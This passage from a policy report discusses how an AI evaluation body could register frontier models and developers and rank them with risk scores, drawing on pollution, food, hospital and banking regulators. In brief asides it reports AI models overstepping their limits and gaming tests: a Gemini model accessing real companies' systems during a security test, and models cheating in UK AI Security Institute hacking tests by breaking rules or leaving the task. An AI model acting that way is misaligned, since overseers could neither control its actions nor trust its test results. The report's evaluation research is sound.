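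*Computing at run time.* A model can also get better results by computing for longer when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use this example to show how a threshold based on training can miss a capable model. They add that a user could run dozens of small models together on one task, and that the lower compute used to train each one is no reason to assume the group is safer than a single large model. An evaluator's list entry should therefore record how much run-time computing the developer or its customers can afford, since the same weights can perform very differently depending on the amount used.

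*Specialised biology models.* The EU threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The guidelines exclude a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP because it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and the same reasoning would exclude a model that designs proteins. The Commission can't use Annex XIII to designate such a model either, because the annex also covers only general-purpose models. The British institute acknowledged this gap when it chose general capability as its criterion. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI addressed it with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

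*Fine-tuned derivatives.* Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who trains another developer's model further normally becomes responsible for the result only if the extra training takes more than a third of the original compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means 10^25 FLOP of further training, which equals the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission chose a proportion because changing a large model takes more compute than changing a small one, and it admits that few modifications currently qualify. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that law-firm clients have quickly changed what a model could do by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the original compute. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could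 still act on a smaller modification that greatly raised the risk, but it would first have to find out about it.

*Models used only inside the company.* The Act imposes duties on whoever places a model on the EU market. The guidelines extend these duties to internal use when a model is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research seems to fall outside that wording. The Commission says developers of advanced models have duties from the start of the main training run until the model is retired, but legal experts told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there is no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. One of them, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the Act "product legislation".

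The dispute matters because models have already done damage at this stage. Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test. SB 53 is clearer about internal use. It requires large frontier developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The requirement only helps if the developer has recognised that the model is covered and has assessed it.

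### Listing developers instead of models

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, conclude from problems like these that the law should cover large AI developers. It could, for example, apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so the list would be short, and they expect it to change much more slowly than a list of models.

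One of their arguments is that training compute, once a fairly clear quantity, has become harder to define because developers now restart failed runs, generate their own training data and use AI to discover better training methods. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of that counts, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. A model-based rule must also define a new model, which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine the ones they have. A law that covers companies instead can simply require regular reports on whatever they are training, storing or deploying.

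Some dangers would not show up in any test of a single model, so an evaluator that looks only at listed models would miss them. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign state steals it, fail to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when one is a capable agent that knows little biology and the other is a weaker model that knows how to make a pathogen.

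They also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. Evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure many of these capabilities, and the capabilities may emerge during training, before anyone outside the developer can test for them. And if finding a dangerous capability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look for one. This last objection also applies to the American designation of covered frontier models, since developers decide whether to ask for the test.

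Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could deal with this, because banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one and there are few frontier developers to watch. They argue that developer-based rules would still be necessary if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models well behind the frontier, but admit they have no very good solution for models from developers the rules don't cover.

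That is a serious gap for evaluation bodies, because a cheap open-weight model may be the one they need to test. The British and American institutes can't audit a Chinese company's research spending, but they can download its model and measure it. Evaluation bodies can also use compute to identify a first dangerous model from a company that has never been on a list.

The two approaches work better together. An evaluation body can use a list of developers to decide whose security, internal use and incident reporting to examine, and a list of models to decide what to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed rule, under which training one sufficiently large model brings a developer's other risky activities into scope. They call it a possible intermediate step, but for evaluators it looks like the better permanent arrangement, provided they can also add a dangerous model whose developer is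 too small to qualify.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the problem of growth

Thresholds based on company size can fall behind, because companies can grow faster than supervision adjusts. Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank that April.

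The Federal Reserve sorted banks by total assets. One team supervised regional banks with $10 billion to $100 billion, and another, with more staff and stricter requirements, supervised larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It moved to the large-bank team in 2021, but that team did not issue its first ratings of the company until August 2022. The bank would not have faced its first supervisory stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in a severe downturn, until 2024.

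The rules had also become looser. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the strictest standards applied automatically, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed its requirements for mid-sized banks. The review found that these changes, and a shift towards less assertive supervision, had lowered standards and slowed supervisors. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

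The threshold was only one cause. The review blamed the bank's managers first, and those 31 findings show that supervisors had seen many of the problems without forcing the bank to fix them. But the size categories made the delay worse, because supervision stayed light while the bank was growing fastest, and the new team then needed time to learn about a bank that had already changed.

An AI developer can outgrow its category faster than a bank can. California's revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply in January could spend almost twelve months under the lighter rules. A developer well behind the frontier can also catch up through a single training run, with no change in revenue. An evaluation body could reduce the delay by acting on planned compute and rapid growth, and by starting its first assessment before a developer crosses the threshold.

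### What a usable register needs

A register for AI evaluation should take notifications before training or release. Early notice gives evaluators time to prepare their tests. The EU system shows that developers can provide it, since they have to plan their compute anyway. A useful notification would also name any larger model the developer is distilling from, so that evaluators can trace a small model's abilities to their source. To cover internal models, the duty to notify should begin at training or first substantial use, whichever comes first, not at sale. Developers should update the entry when they add tools, greatly increase run-time compute or release the weights.

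The body also needs the power to designate models and developers that no threshold covers. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is a good starting point because the Commission can consider many kinds of evidence and act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its main fault is that it covers only general-purpose models, which excludes the specialised biology models for which a catch-all would be most useful. A broad power also needs protection against arbitrary use. In the EU, a developer with new reasons can ask for reassessment six months after designation, and a body that designates on limited evidence should probably have to review its decision sooner.

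Neither measure will reveal a developer that stays silent. The Commission can fine a company for failing to notify it of a model, but only after learning that the model exists, so somebody has to search for unreported models. Public model libraries are the easiest place to start, because evaluators can download new open-weight models, including fine-tuned versions of known ones, and run automated tests on those that look unusually capable. If the body in the earlier example, which has 180 evaluator-weeks a year, spent one evaluator-week checking each of ten unlisted models in a single risk area, that would take less than 6 per cent of its capacity.

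Internal models are much harder to find. Large purchases of chips or rented computing suggest that a company is training a large model, and a regulator like the AI Office can then follow up with a formal request for information. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements can only ask, so its register should record which developers have declined to answer.

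## How a risk score is calculated

Once an evaluation body has a list of models and developers, it can rank them with a risk score. A score needs inputs (facts or judgements about what is being scored), weights that set how much each input counts, a formula that combines them, and an output such as a number or a letter. British and Canadian schemes for pollution, food and finance differ on all four, and some measure something other than danger.

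### OPRA, a score for pollution

The Environment Agency developed Operator and Pollution Risk Appraisal (OPRA) in the 1990s for major industrial processes in England and Wales. *System for assessing pollution risk* (1998), a trade journal's report of the launch, describes a scheme that scored the danger of the process separately from the operator's performance in managing it. To judge the danger, an inspector picked the substance on site with the highest environmental risk to represent the process. A certified management system counted in the operator's favour, but a high rating depended on direct evidence, such as good maintenance. The scheme also scored perceived risk, so a process could gain points for its smell.

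By 2017 OPRA also covered waste sites and had five parts, set out in the Environment Agency's *Environmental Permitting Regulations Operational Risk Appraisal (Opra for EPR) version 3.91* (2017). Complexity, emissions and location described the hazard, while operator performance and compliance described the management. Each part received a letter from A, the lowest risk, to E or F. The Environment Agency added the five parts together to get a total risk score.

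In the emissions part, each substance had an index, which was the largest amount a permit allowed in a year divided by a threshold for that substance. The Environment Agency's *How to complete and Opra spreadsheet for Installations* gives the example of a plant that may release 650 milligrams of nitrogen oxides in each cubic metre of gas. At 8,000 cubic metres an hour for 50 weeks, the plant may release 43.7 tonnes a year. The threshold was 10 tonnes, so the index was about 4. The Agency added the indices for everything the plant released to the air and converted the sum to a letter. A sum under 10 was an A, 10 to 99 a B, 100 to 999 a C, and so on, with each letter standing for roughly ten times the emissions of the one before.

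In the Environment Agency's *Opra Scheme for Installations* (2017), a breach of permit conditions in the most serious category scored 60 points, and breaches in the next three categories scored 31, 4 and 0.1. The Agency based these points on how much extra work each kind of breach usually made for its staff. For the most serious breaches, it also took into account that it recovered some of its costs by prosecuting. A site was put in band D for one breach in the most serious category or fifteen in the third.

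Workload is a reasonable basis for setting fees, which was one of OPRA's purposes. According to the Environment Agency's *Permit Compliance*, sites with the best compliance got a 5 per cent discount on their annual charge and sites with the worst paid three times the standard rate. But Black and Baldwin point out that when higher-risk firms pay more, a regulator that needs money may put firms into higher categories. Workload is also a poor guide to danger, so an evaluation body that copied OPRA's points would partly be ranking developers by how much work they made for its staff. The Agency withdrew this version of OPRA in March 2019.

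### The Canadian food model

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's Establishment-based Risk Assessment model starts from illness. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents the loss of one year of full health. As the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Audit of Establishment-based Risk Assessment Model* (2025) explains, the model covers 18 pathogens that cause over 99 per cent of the country's microbial food-borne disease. It estimates how many DALYs each pathogen causes through each product, such as cheese made from pasteurized milk, and assigns every plant a share according to how much of the product it makes. In simplified form:

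risk = (DALYs caused by the product × the plant's share of national supply) × adjustment

The model adds up the part in brackets for all of a plant's products. The adjustment then raises or lowers the total according to the plant's processing steps, precautions and record. Of the 16 factors, six are inherent, including the share of food that goes to hospitals and daycare centres. Another six are precautions, such as a full-time quality assurance employee, and four come from inspections, enforcement, recalls and complaints. The result places the plant in one of seven categories, with category 1 the riskiest.

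The weights come from experts. Since 2013 the agency has run six exercises in which food safety specialists from government, universities and industry chose the factors, judged their importance or attributed illnesses to products. For a related model covering feed mills, All About Feed's *Canada develops risk assessment model for feed mills* reports that 28 experts weighted the criteria over two rounds. The agency tested the food model by comparing its results with the assessments of senior inspectors. That comparison can reveal a formula that gives absurd results, but it would miss any mistakes the model and the inspectors share.

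The auditors had the agency run an imaginary dairy through the model to see what changed its score. With 15 million kilograms of production and a clean record, the dairy scored 0.3843, which put it in category 5. Two unsatisfactory results for sanitation raised the score to 3.1010 and moved the dairy to category 4. Typing an extra zero into the production volume also moved it to category 4, with a score of 3.8429. A single confirmed complaint raised the score only to 0.4129.

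The Canadian model also keeps its intermediate results. Food in Canada reports that it gives each plant an inherent risk, a mitigated risk that accounts for the plant's precautions, and a final risk that also accounts for its compliance record. Inspectors can therefore distinguish a plant that makes fairly safe food from one that makes dangerous food carefully, whose final score will stay low only while it maintains its precautions.

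### Food hygiene points and ARROW

Some other schemes rely more on the judgement of individual officials. Council officers in England score food businesses under the Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Code of Practice (England)* (2025), and the score determines how soon an inspector returns. The score combines the hazard, including the type of food and who eats it, with what the officer finds on the premises. The officer also gives points for confidence in management, from 0 for the best businesses to 30 for the worst. Cornwall Council's *Guide to food inspection scores* describes a business that scores 30 as having a poor record and little or no technical knowledge.

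The published hygiene rating leaves out the hazard. According to NCASS (2022), a caterers' trade association, the rating adds up scores for hygiene procedures, the structure of the premises and confidence in management. The first two are each worth up to 25 points, and the officer's opinion of the managers can count for more than the state of the kitchen. A shop that sells wrapped biscuits and a restaurant that serves raw fish can both get the top rating, although an inspector has good reason to visit the restaurant more often. The Food Standards Agency sets the points nationally, and in 2023 it consulted on a new scheme that would use a decision matrix to set inspection intervals.

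The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British financial firms until 2013, used the common formula of impact times probability in its ARROW system, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework*. Impact meant damage to the FSA's legal objectives, such as market confidence and consumer protection. According to the National Audit Office's *A Review under Section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act* (2007), the FSA used a firm's size as a proxy for impact in most areas. It gave each of the 1,000 largest firms a dedicated supervisor and automatically checked smaller firms' financial returns against 24 criteria.

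Supervisors estimated probability by rating a firm's business environment, business model, controls and governance on four levels from low to high. Panels of senior staff reviewed these ratings, so ARROW relied mainly on professional judgement that colleagues had challenged. An example in the National Audit Office's review has several high ratings but a medium-low overall probability. Combining ratings this way can hide a single severe weakness. The FSA also did very little probability analysis for firms it had already judged to be low impact, so underestimating a firm's impact could stop it from looking further.

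### Hazard and management in an AI score

For AI, the division between hazard and management could look like this:

| Input | What an evaluation body could record | Similar input in an inspectorate's score |
|---|---|---|
| *Hazard* | | |
| Capability | Results on tests of hacking, biology or autonomous work | Hazardous substances on site |
| Reach | Number of users and of products built on the model | Volume of food produced |
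| Irreversibility | Whether the weights are public or the developer can withdraw the model | Groundwater under the site |
| Access to tools | Ability to run code, browse the web or control equipment | Processing steps |
| *Management* | | |
| Safeguards | Time that specialists need to get harmful help | Precautions against contamination |
| Security | Protection of the weights against theft | Valves that stop a spill reaching a river |
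| Incident record | Number and seriousness of incidents, and time taken to fix the cause | Recalls and permit breaches |
| Candour | Requests refused, and developer's claims that tests contradicted | Confidence in management |

The hazard inputs mostly describe a model, and the management inputs describe its developer. OPRA recorded a conviction only against the site where the offence took place, even if the company ran several. That would be a mistake for AI, because the same security team and release process usually protect all of a developer's models. An incident with one model should count against the others unless the developer can show that the cause was specific to that model. Older incidents should count for less, though. OPRA ignored most enforcement notices after one year and formal cautions after three, and the Canadian model counts complaints for one year and recalls for five.

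OPRA's early rule about certificates would also be worth copying. A published safety policy is easy to write, so it should earn a developer little credit until someone has checked that staff follow it.

A risk score also depends on how the formula combines hazard and management. If it adds them, as OPRA did, good management takes the same number of points off every site. If it multiplies them, good management removes a proportion of the hazard, so it makes the biggest difference where the hazard is greatest. Multiplying suits AI better because safeguards work by making a dangerous ability harder to use. In an open-weight model, safeguards should reduce the hazard by almost nothing, because users can remove them.

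When one failure would defeat all the other protections, the weakest management input should decide the rating. Averaging the inputs would repeat the problem in the ARROW example. If a thief can steal a model's weights, even excellent safeguards on the developer's own servers won't restrain the thief.

### Four invented models

In this invented example, an evaluation body rates four models from 1 to 5 for both impact (how bad the harm could be) and likelihood, then multiplies the two ratings.

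| Model | Impact | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed frontier model | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| B: open-weight model some months behind the frontier | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| D: unreleased model that a company uses internally | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| C: small firm's biology model | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The body would examine A first and C last. Suppose someone then publishes a version of B with its refusals removed, and the body raises B's likelihood from 3 to 4. B's risk score becomes 16, and it moves to the top. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree by one point on a scale like this, so which model gets tested first may depend on who did the scoring.

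A deeper problem is that the ratings are ordinal: they show order but not the distance between steps. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying ratings gives a number with no fixed meaning. Suppose each step in impact stands for ten times more harm, so that a 4 means 100 units and a 5 means 1,000, and that likelihoods of 2, 3 and 4 mean chances of 1, 3 and 9 per cent. The expected harm is then 30 units for A, 10 for D, 3 for B and 1 for C. D now ranks above B, although the ratings have not changed. Raising B's likelihood to 4 increases its expected harm to 9 units, which puts it third, whereas multiplying the ratings would put it first.

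Part of the ranking is the same whatever scale is used. Before the change to B, A is at least as high as every other model on both ratings and C is at least as low, so only the order of B and D depends on the size of the steps. B is likelier to cause harm, but D could cause more. After the change, the order of A and B also depends on the size of the steps. An evaluation body can find these pairs by comparing the two ratings separately, and should treat each pair as undecided until it has better evidence.

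It could also define how much each point represents. If each point on the impact and likelihood scales stands for a tenfold increase, adding the scores is correct, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves. A then scores 8, B and D score 7, and C scores 6. OPRA's emission letters already worked in tenfold steps. The Canadian model largely avoids the problem because it starts from an estimated quantity of illness, but nobody has a comparable record of harm from AI-assisted biological weapons.

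### Proposals for AI risk tiers

Some researchers want AI developers and regulators to make numerical estimates wherever they can. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts organised by a research group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, to develop a standard. A risk tier is a category of expected harm with precautions set in advance. A system in a high tier might need stronger safeguards before release, and the developer would not release it if no precaution could make the risk acceptable.

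In the proposal's example of using actual probabilities, society might accept an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95 per cent chance, and a 1 per cent chance of a serious harm but not a 5 per cent chance. Probabilities have a meaning that ratings from 1 to 5 lack, and later events can show whether they were too high or too low.

Caputo and colleagues think risk could be quantified soonest for hacking. They expect minor attacks to come before major ones, which would give analysts something to learn from, and organisations already report cyber incidents. For other risks, the margins of error may be too wide. Where a risk can't be quantified, they propose using scenarios instead. A system that shows partial signs of a harmful scenario goes in a lower tier, and one that shows the full scenario goes in the highest. If scenarios can't be used either, the tier depends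 on capability tests alone.

Caputo and colleagues describe capability tests as the weakest basis of the three, although most AI risk management has relied on them. Tests can miss a model with a "jagged" profile, meaning that it is strong in one dangerous skill and ordinary in others. They also show only the minimum a model can do, since better prompting or tools may bring out more. And they provide little information about who would misuse the model. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government institutes supply that information, such as what malicious groups can already do without AI, because developers are badly placed to collect it.

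Tiers would help evaluation bodies decide what should follow a test more than they would help them choose what to test. If every leading model belongs in the top tier, the tier can't determine which one to examine first. A tier based on test results also arrives after the body has chosen what to test. The proposal partly addresses this by classifying a system repeatedly, starting before training with an estimate of its capabilities. That early estimate could be used directly in a selection score if someone other than the developer checks it. Caputo and colleagues observe that frontier companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable where regulators have not stepped in. A company that also assigned its own tier would influence how closely outsiders examined it.

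### Scoring what nobody knows

Every scheme needs a rule for missing information, and that rule can matter as much as the weights. During the period covered by the audit of the Canadian model, food companies did not have to complete the questionnaire about their products and precautions. Completion rates ranged from 65 to 94 per cent depending on the type of food. When a plant did not complete the questionnaire, the model assigned the plant an average category for its type of food, so any plant worse than average did better by not answering. During the audit, the agency decided to make the questionnaire compulsory for getting, renewing or changing a licence.

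Missing complaints had a worse effect. Between April and December 2024, 76.0 per cent of complaint files did not reach the model because the agency's old complaints database lacked the information needed to link them to a plant, and 15.6 per cent did not reach it because of data entry errors. As a result, a plant with many lost complaints could look the same as one with none. An AI developer with poor monitoring could benefit in the same way, since incidents that it never detects can't appear in its record.

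The Environment Agency sometimes assumed the worst when it scored a site. Under its *Opra Scheme for Waste Facilities* (2017), if a permit allowed hazardous waste without limiting the amount, the Agency counted the site's entire tonnage as hazardous. The operator could lower its score by accepting a limit. The Agency was more lenient with new operators, who could claim credit for management procedures they were still writing. Inspectors were likely to check on their first visit that the procedures existed, and the Agency would correct the score if they didn't.

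Under the FSA's handbook, supervisors judged impact and probability, then separately considered how confident they were in the information behind that judgement. Their confidence could change how they supervised the firm. For example, they could leave alone a low-scoring firm with reliable records, but might visit one with the same score and almost no records.

This can reorder the four invented models. Suppose outsiders have tested A thoroughly, so its likelihood stays at 3. Evaluators can't agree whether B's is 3 or 4. Nobody outside the companies has tested C or D, whose likelihoods could be anywhere from 1 to 4. A still scores 15, but B now ranges from 12 to 16, C from 4 to 16 and D from 5 to 20. Ranked by the top of the range, D comes first, B and C tie for second, and A comes last. A milder rule could add one point to the likelihood of any model that no outside body has tested. D would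 then tie with A at 15, and C with B at 12.

When evidence is missing, the evaluation body should choose a value based on why it is missing. If the developer could supply the evidence but refuses, the body should enter the worst plausible value, as OPRA did with unlimited hazardous waste. If nobody has the evidence, perhaps because no good test exists, the developer hasn't hidden anything, so the body should record a range and consider a short check to narrow it. The body shouldn't rank every model by its worst case, because it knows little about most models and would end up investigating all of them.

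D's developer, for example, could let evaluators test the model and see records of its internal use. If the evaluators found strict limits on what the model can access, D's likelihood might stay at 2 and its score at 10. If the developer refused, the body would enter a likelihood of 4, and D would go to the top of the list with a score of 20.

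## How accurate risk scores have proved

A formula that looks sensible can still send inspectors to the wrong places, so its scores need to be compared with what inspectors later find. Researchers have done this for restaurants, hospitals and polluting facilities. The results ranged from a score for English hospitals that was wrong slightly more often than it was right to a score for American hazardous waste sites that identified many more serious violators than the inspectorate's own staff did.

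### Restaurants in Chicago

Chicago's health department inspects more than 15,000 food businesses, most of them twice a year. In 2015 it began scheduling these visits with a statistical model that estimates the chance of finding a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. The model's inputs include past violations, the time since the last inspection, alcohol and tobacco licences, and burglaries nearby. The model changes only the order of the visits, so if it predicts well, inspectors find the same problems sooner.

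Chicago fitted its food inspection forecasting model to 17,075 inspections, 14.1 per cent of which had found a critical violation, and then tested it by reordering 1,637 later inspections by predicted risk. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) reports that in the new order, inspectors would have reached restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average. The first half of the reordered schedule contained 69 per cent of these restaurants, compared with about 50 per cent for a random order. The benefit varied a lot, and inspectors would have reached some of these restaurants later than they did.

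The strongest predictor in the model was which inspector had made the previous visit. The city had sorted inspectors into six groups to protect their identities. One group found critical violations in 40.6 per cent of its inspections and another in 2.4 per cent. If an inspector from the first group had made the last visit, the model multiplied the restaurant's odds of a violation by 4.7, even if that visit had found nothing wrong. A critical violation at the last visit multiplied the odds by only about 1.5.

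Those restaurants may have been worse, since inspectors found critical violations at 43 of the 99 in the test data. But if the first group was stricter, the model had partly learned to predict inspectors' strictness instead of restaurants' hygiene. Kannan and colleagues cite a study from Tennessee that found large differences among 190 restaurant inspectors. A score for AI models could go wrong in the same way. If one developer's models always went to the most skilled red team, that developer would end up with the worst record. An evaluation body should therefore record who tested each model and for how long.

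The simulation also assumed that a violation found on one day would have been there on any other day in the test period. That is doubtful, because Kannan and colleagues found that temperature violations were more common in warm months. They also found that after the city started using the model, violation rates rose in both routine inspections and those prompted by complaints. If inspectors were catching problems earlier, complaint inspections should have found no more violations than before. City staff said that changes to the inspection programme could explain the rise, so it remains unclear whether the model helped.

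Chicago left complaint inspections out of the data because complaints can be biased. Researchers elsewhere had found that residents were more likely to report food poisoning from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho have warned that a score using consumer reviews can carry the reviewers' prejudices into enforcement. Even so, *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) proposes combining reviews with inspection history. User reports about AI models would need similar care, because people will file more of them about popular models and about models from companies they dislike.

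### Hospitals in England

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates about 30,000 health and care providers. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, which scored each National Health Service hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. The tool used about 150 indicators, from death rates and waiting times to how many staff had a flu vaccination. Each indicator counted 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for a risk and 2 for an elevated risk. A trust's score was its total as a percentage of the worst possible total, and the CQC divided the scores into six bands.

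The CQC had also promised to inspect every trust regardless of its score, which made the scores unusually easy to check. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the results of 103 inspections with each trust's last score before its inspection. In these inspections, large teams of specialists rated the trusts Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. The table groups the first two ratings as good and the last two as poor.

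| Score before the inspection | Good | Poor | Share rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1 to 3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk (bands 4 to 6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The low-scored trusts did slightly worse than the high-scored ones. If a high score counts as a prediction of poor care and a low score as a prediction of good care, the tool's predictions were correct for 49 of the 103 inspections, or 47.6 per cent.

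It was a little better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in the highest band Inadequate, compared with 7 of the other 76. An inspectorate that visited only the highest band would have missed 7 of the 13 Inadequate trusts and visited 21 that were not Inadequate. With so few Inadequate trusts, the difference between the bands could be partly luck.

This second use of the score was right 72.8 per cent of the time. Predicting that no trust would be Inadequate would have been right 87 per cent of the time, but would have identified none of the Inadequate trusts. Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure when the worst cases are rare. An evaluation body should ask how many dangerous models a score missed and how many tests it led the body to waste on safe ones.

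Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the tool failed. It gave every indicator the same weight, so the others may have obscured a few useful ones. Figures for a whole trust can also hide one bad department, and the inspectors' ratings may themselves have been unreliable. A more complicated formula would not obviously work better. According to *Wisdom of patients*, the CQC's previous tool combined hundreds of weighted indicators, and critics objected to its complexity and to the quality and age of its data.

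### Northern Rock

The best-known mistake of the FSA's ARROW system was its low risk rating of Northern Rock. The bank had become Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing short-term from other banks instead of using customers' deposits, according to Scoop's *Cablegate*, the text of an American embassy cable. When banks stopped lending to one another in August 2007, Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for help. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

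Eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that the panel extended the time between major risk reviews from two years to three. According to The Independent, the FSA's internal auditors later found that supervisors had held eight meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007, compared with an average of 43 at comparison firms, and had given it no programme for reducing its risks.

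The auditors identified four main failings. Supervisors did not follow up the weakness in the bank's business model as markets changed, their managers did not check their work properly, too few people worked on the bank, and the FSA did not make full use of the information it had. The last failing suggests that more data alone would not have corrected the rating. The low rating also meant that supervisors had less contact with the bank, and so fewer chances to notice their mistake.

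One failure isn't enough to establish how often ARROW was wrong. That would take the record of all the low-rated firms, including those that survived. It is also uncertain how much the mistake mattered. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reported that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, accepted that the supervision had been below standard but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. According to the FSA statement on Mondo Visione, the FSA's management drew up a programme to improve supervision, and the board confirmed its support for the regulator's general approach.

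*FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) noted that the auditors also had trouble establishing what had happened before the panel met. An evaluation body should write down why it gives a developer a low score and which changes would make that score out of date. One such change would have been a shortage of short-term funding in Northern Rock's case, and could be a tenfold increase in training compute for an AI developer.

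### When dangerous subjects are rare

A risk score's usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of subjects that are dangerous. Suppose an evaluation body scores 1,000 newly published open-weight models, and its score is fairly good, flagging 80 per cent of the dangerous models and only 10 per cent of the safe ones.

| Base rate | Dangerous and flagged | Dangerous and missed | Safe but flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
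|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |

If p is the base rate, s the share of dangerous models that the score flags and f the share of safe models that it flags, then the last column is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

In the first row, the share of flagged models that are dangerous is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7 per cent. The score is equally good in all three rows, but when only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, there are so many safe models that even a small error rate produces 99 false alarms for every 8 correct ones.

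That score still greatly improves the body's chances of finding a dangerous model. If the body has time for seven deep assessments, as in the earlier example, and picks seven of the flagged models at random, it has about a 43 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous model, compared with about 7 per cent if it picks from the whole list. Staff may nevertheless conclude that the score is useless if they see six or seven flagged models in a row turn out to be harmless.

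The base rate in the hospital study was unusually high. Inspectors rated 82 of the 103 trusts poor, so even a random choice would usually have turned up problems. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that the CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, or to choose trusts at random.

AI evaluators will face both situations. Few of the thousands of models in a public library are likely to be able to help with a serious cyber attack, so a score that separates capable models from incapable ones could rule out most of them. Most of the handful of leading models may have the ability, and such a score won't help evaluators choose between those.

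### Outcomes that nobody sees

A real evaluation body would see only part of that table. If it tested only the 107 flagged models in the first row, it would find 8 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones. It would not find out about the 2 dangerous models it had missed, and its records would look the same if it had missed 200. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for the subjects that someone chose to inspect. A new score built from those records would also be based on no data about the kinds of model that the old score did not flag, unless the body had tested some of them at random.

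The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had this problem with hazardous waste sites. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* describes a model that predicts where inspectors would find severe violations. The data covered only the roughly 2 per cent of sites that inspectors had visited. From these data, the researchers estimated that the model would raise the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a severe violation, by 46 per cent, but they could not know whether that would hold for the remaining sites.

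They therefore ran a national field test over several years. The EPA chose half of the facilities to inspect and the model chose the other half, according to a talk summary from Bay Area Science. The model raised the hit rate by 79 per cent, so if inspectors found 10 severe violators at 100 sites the agency chose, they would find about 18 at 100 sites the model chose. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because inspectors visited both sets of sites. It can't show how many violators both the agency and the model missed, because nobody inspected the sites that neither chose.

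Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, studied a larger group of sites but did not run a field test. They estimated which facilities would fail an inspection under the Clean Water Act, the main American law on water pollution. The Act covers more than 300,000 facilities, according to Stanford News (2018). They calculated that moving inspections to the facilities most likely to be in violation would detect over seven times as many violations as current practice.

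But a plan like that would ignore the limits on what each state can inspect and leave low-scored facilities with almost no chance of a visit, which their operators would eventually notice. When the researchers guaranteed every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept within each state's budget, the gain fell to about double. A Stanford policy brief from SIEPR also gives this lower figure, which is more useful because an agency could carry out the plan behind it.

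AI evaluation bodies may also be unable to test the models that a score ranks highest. The top-ranked model may be unreleased and its developer may refuse access, or it may be a biology model when the only available team specialises in hacking. The body should estimate the benefit of a score from the tests it could carry out.

### The predictors available for AI

Training compute gives a reasonable first estimate of what a model can do, but is a worse guide to how it will behave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results on how often models cheated in its hacking tests by breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal. CyberScoop reported that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspected training techniques were responsible.

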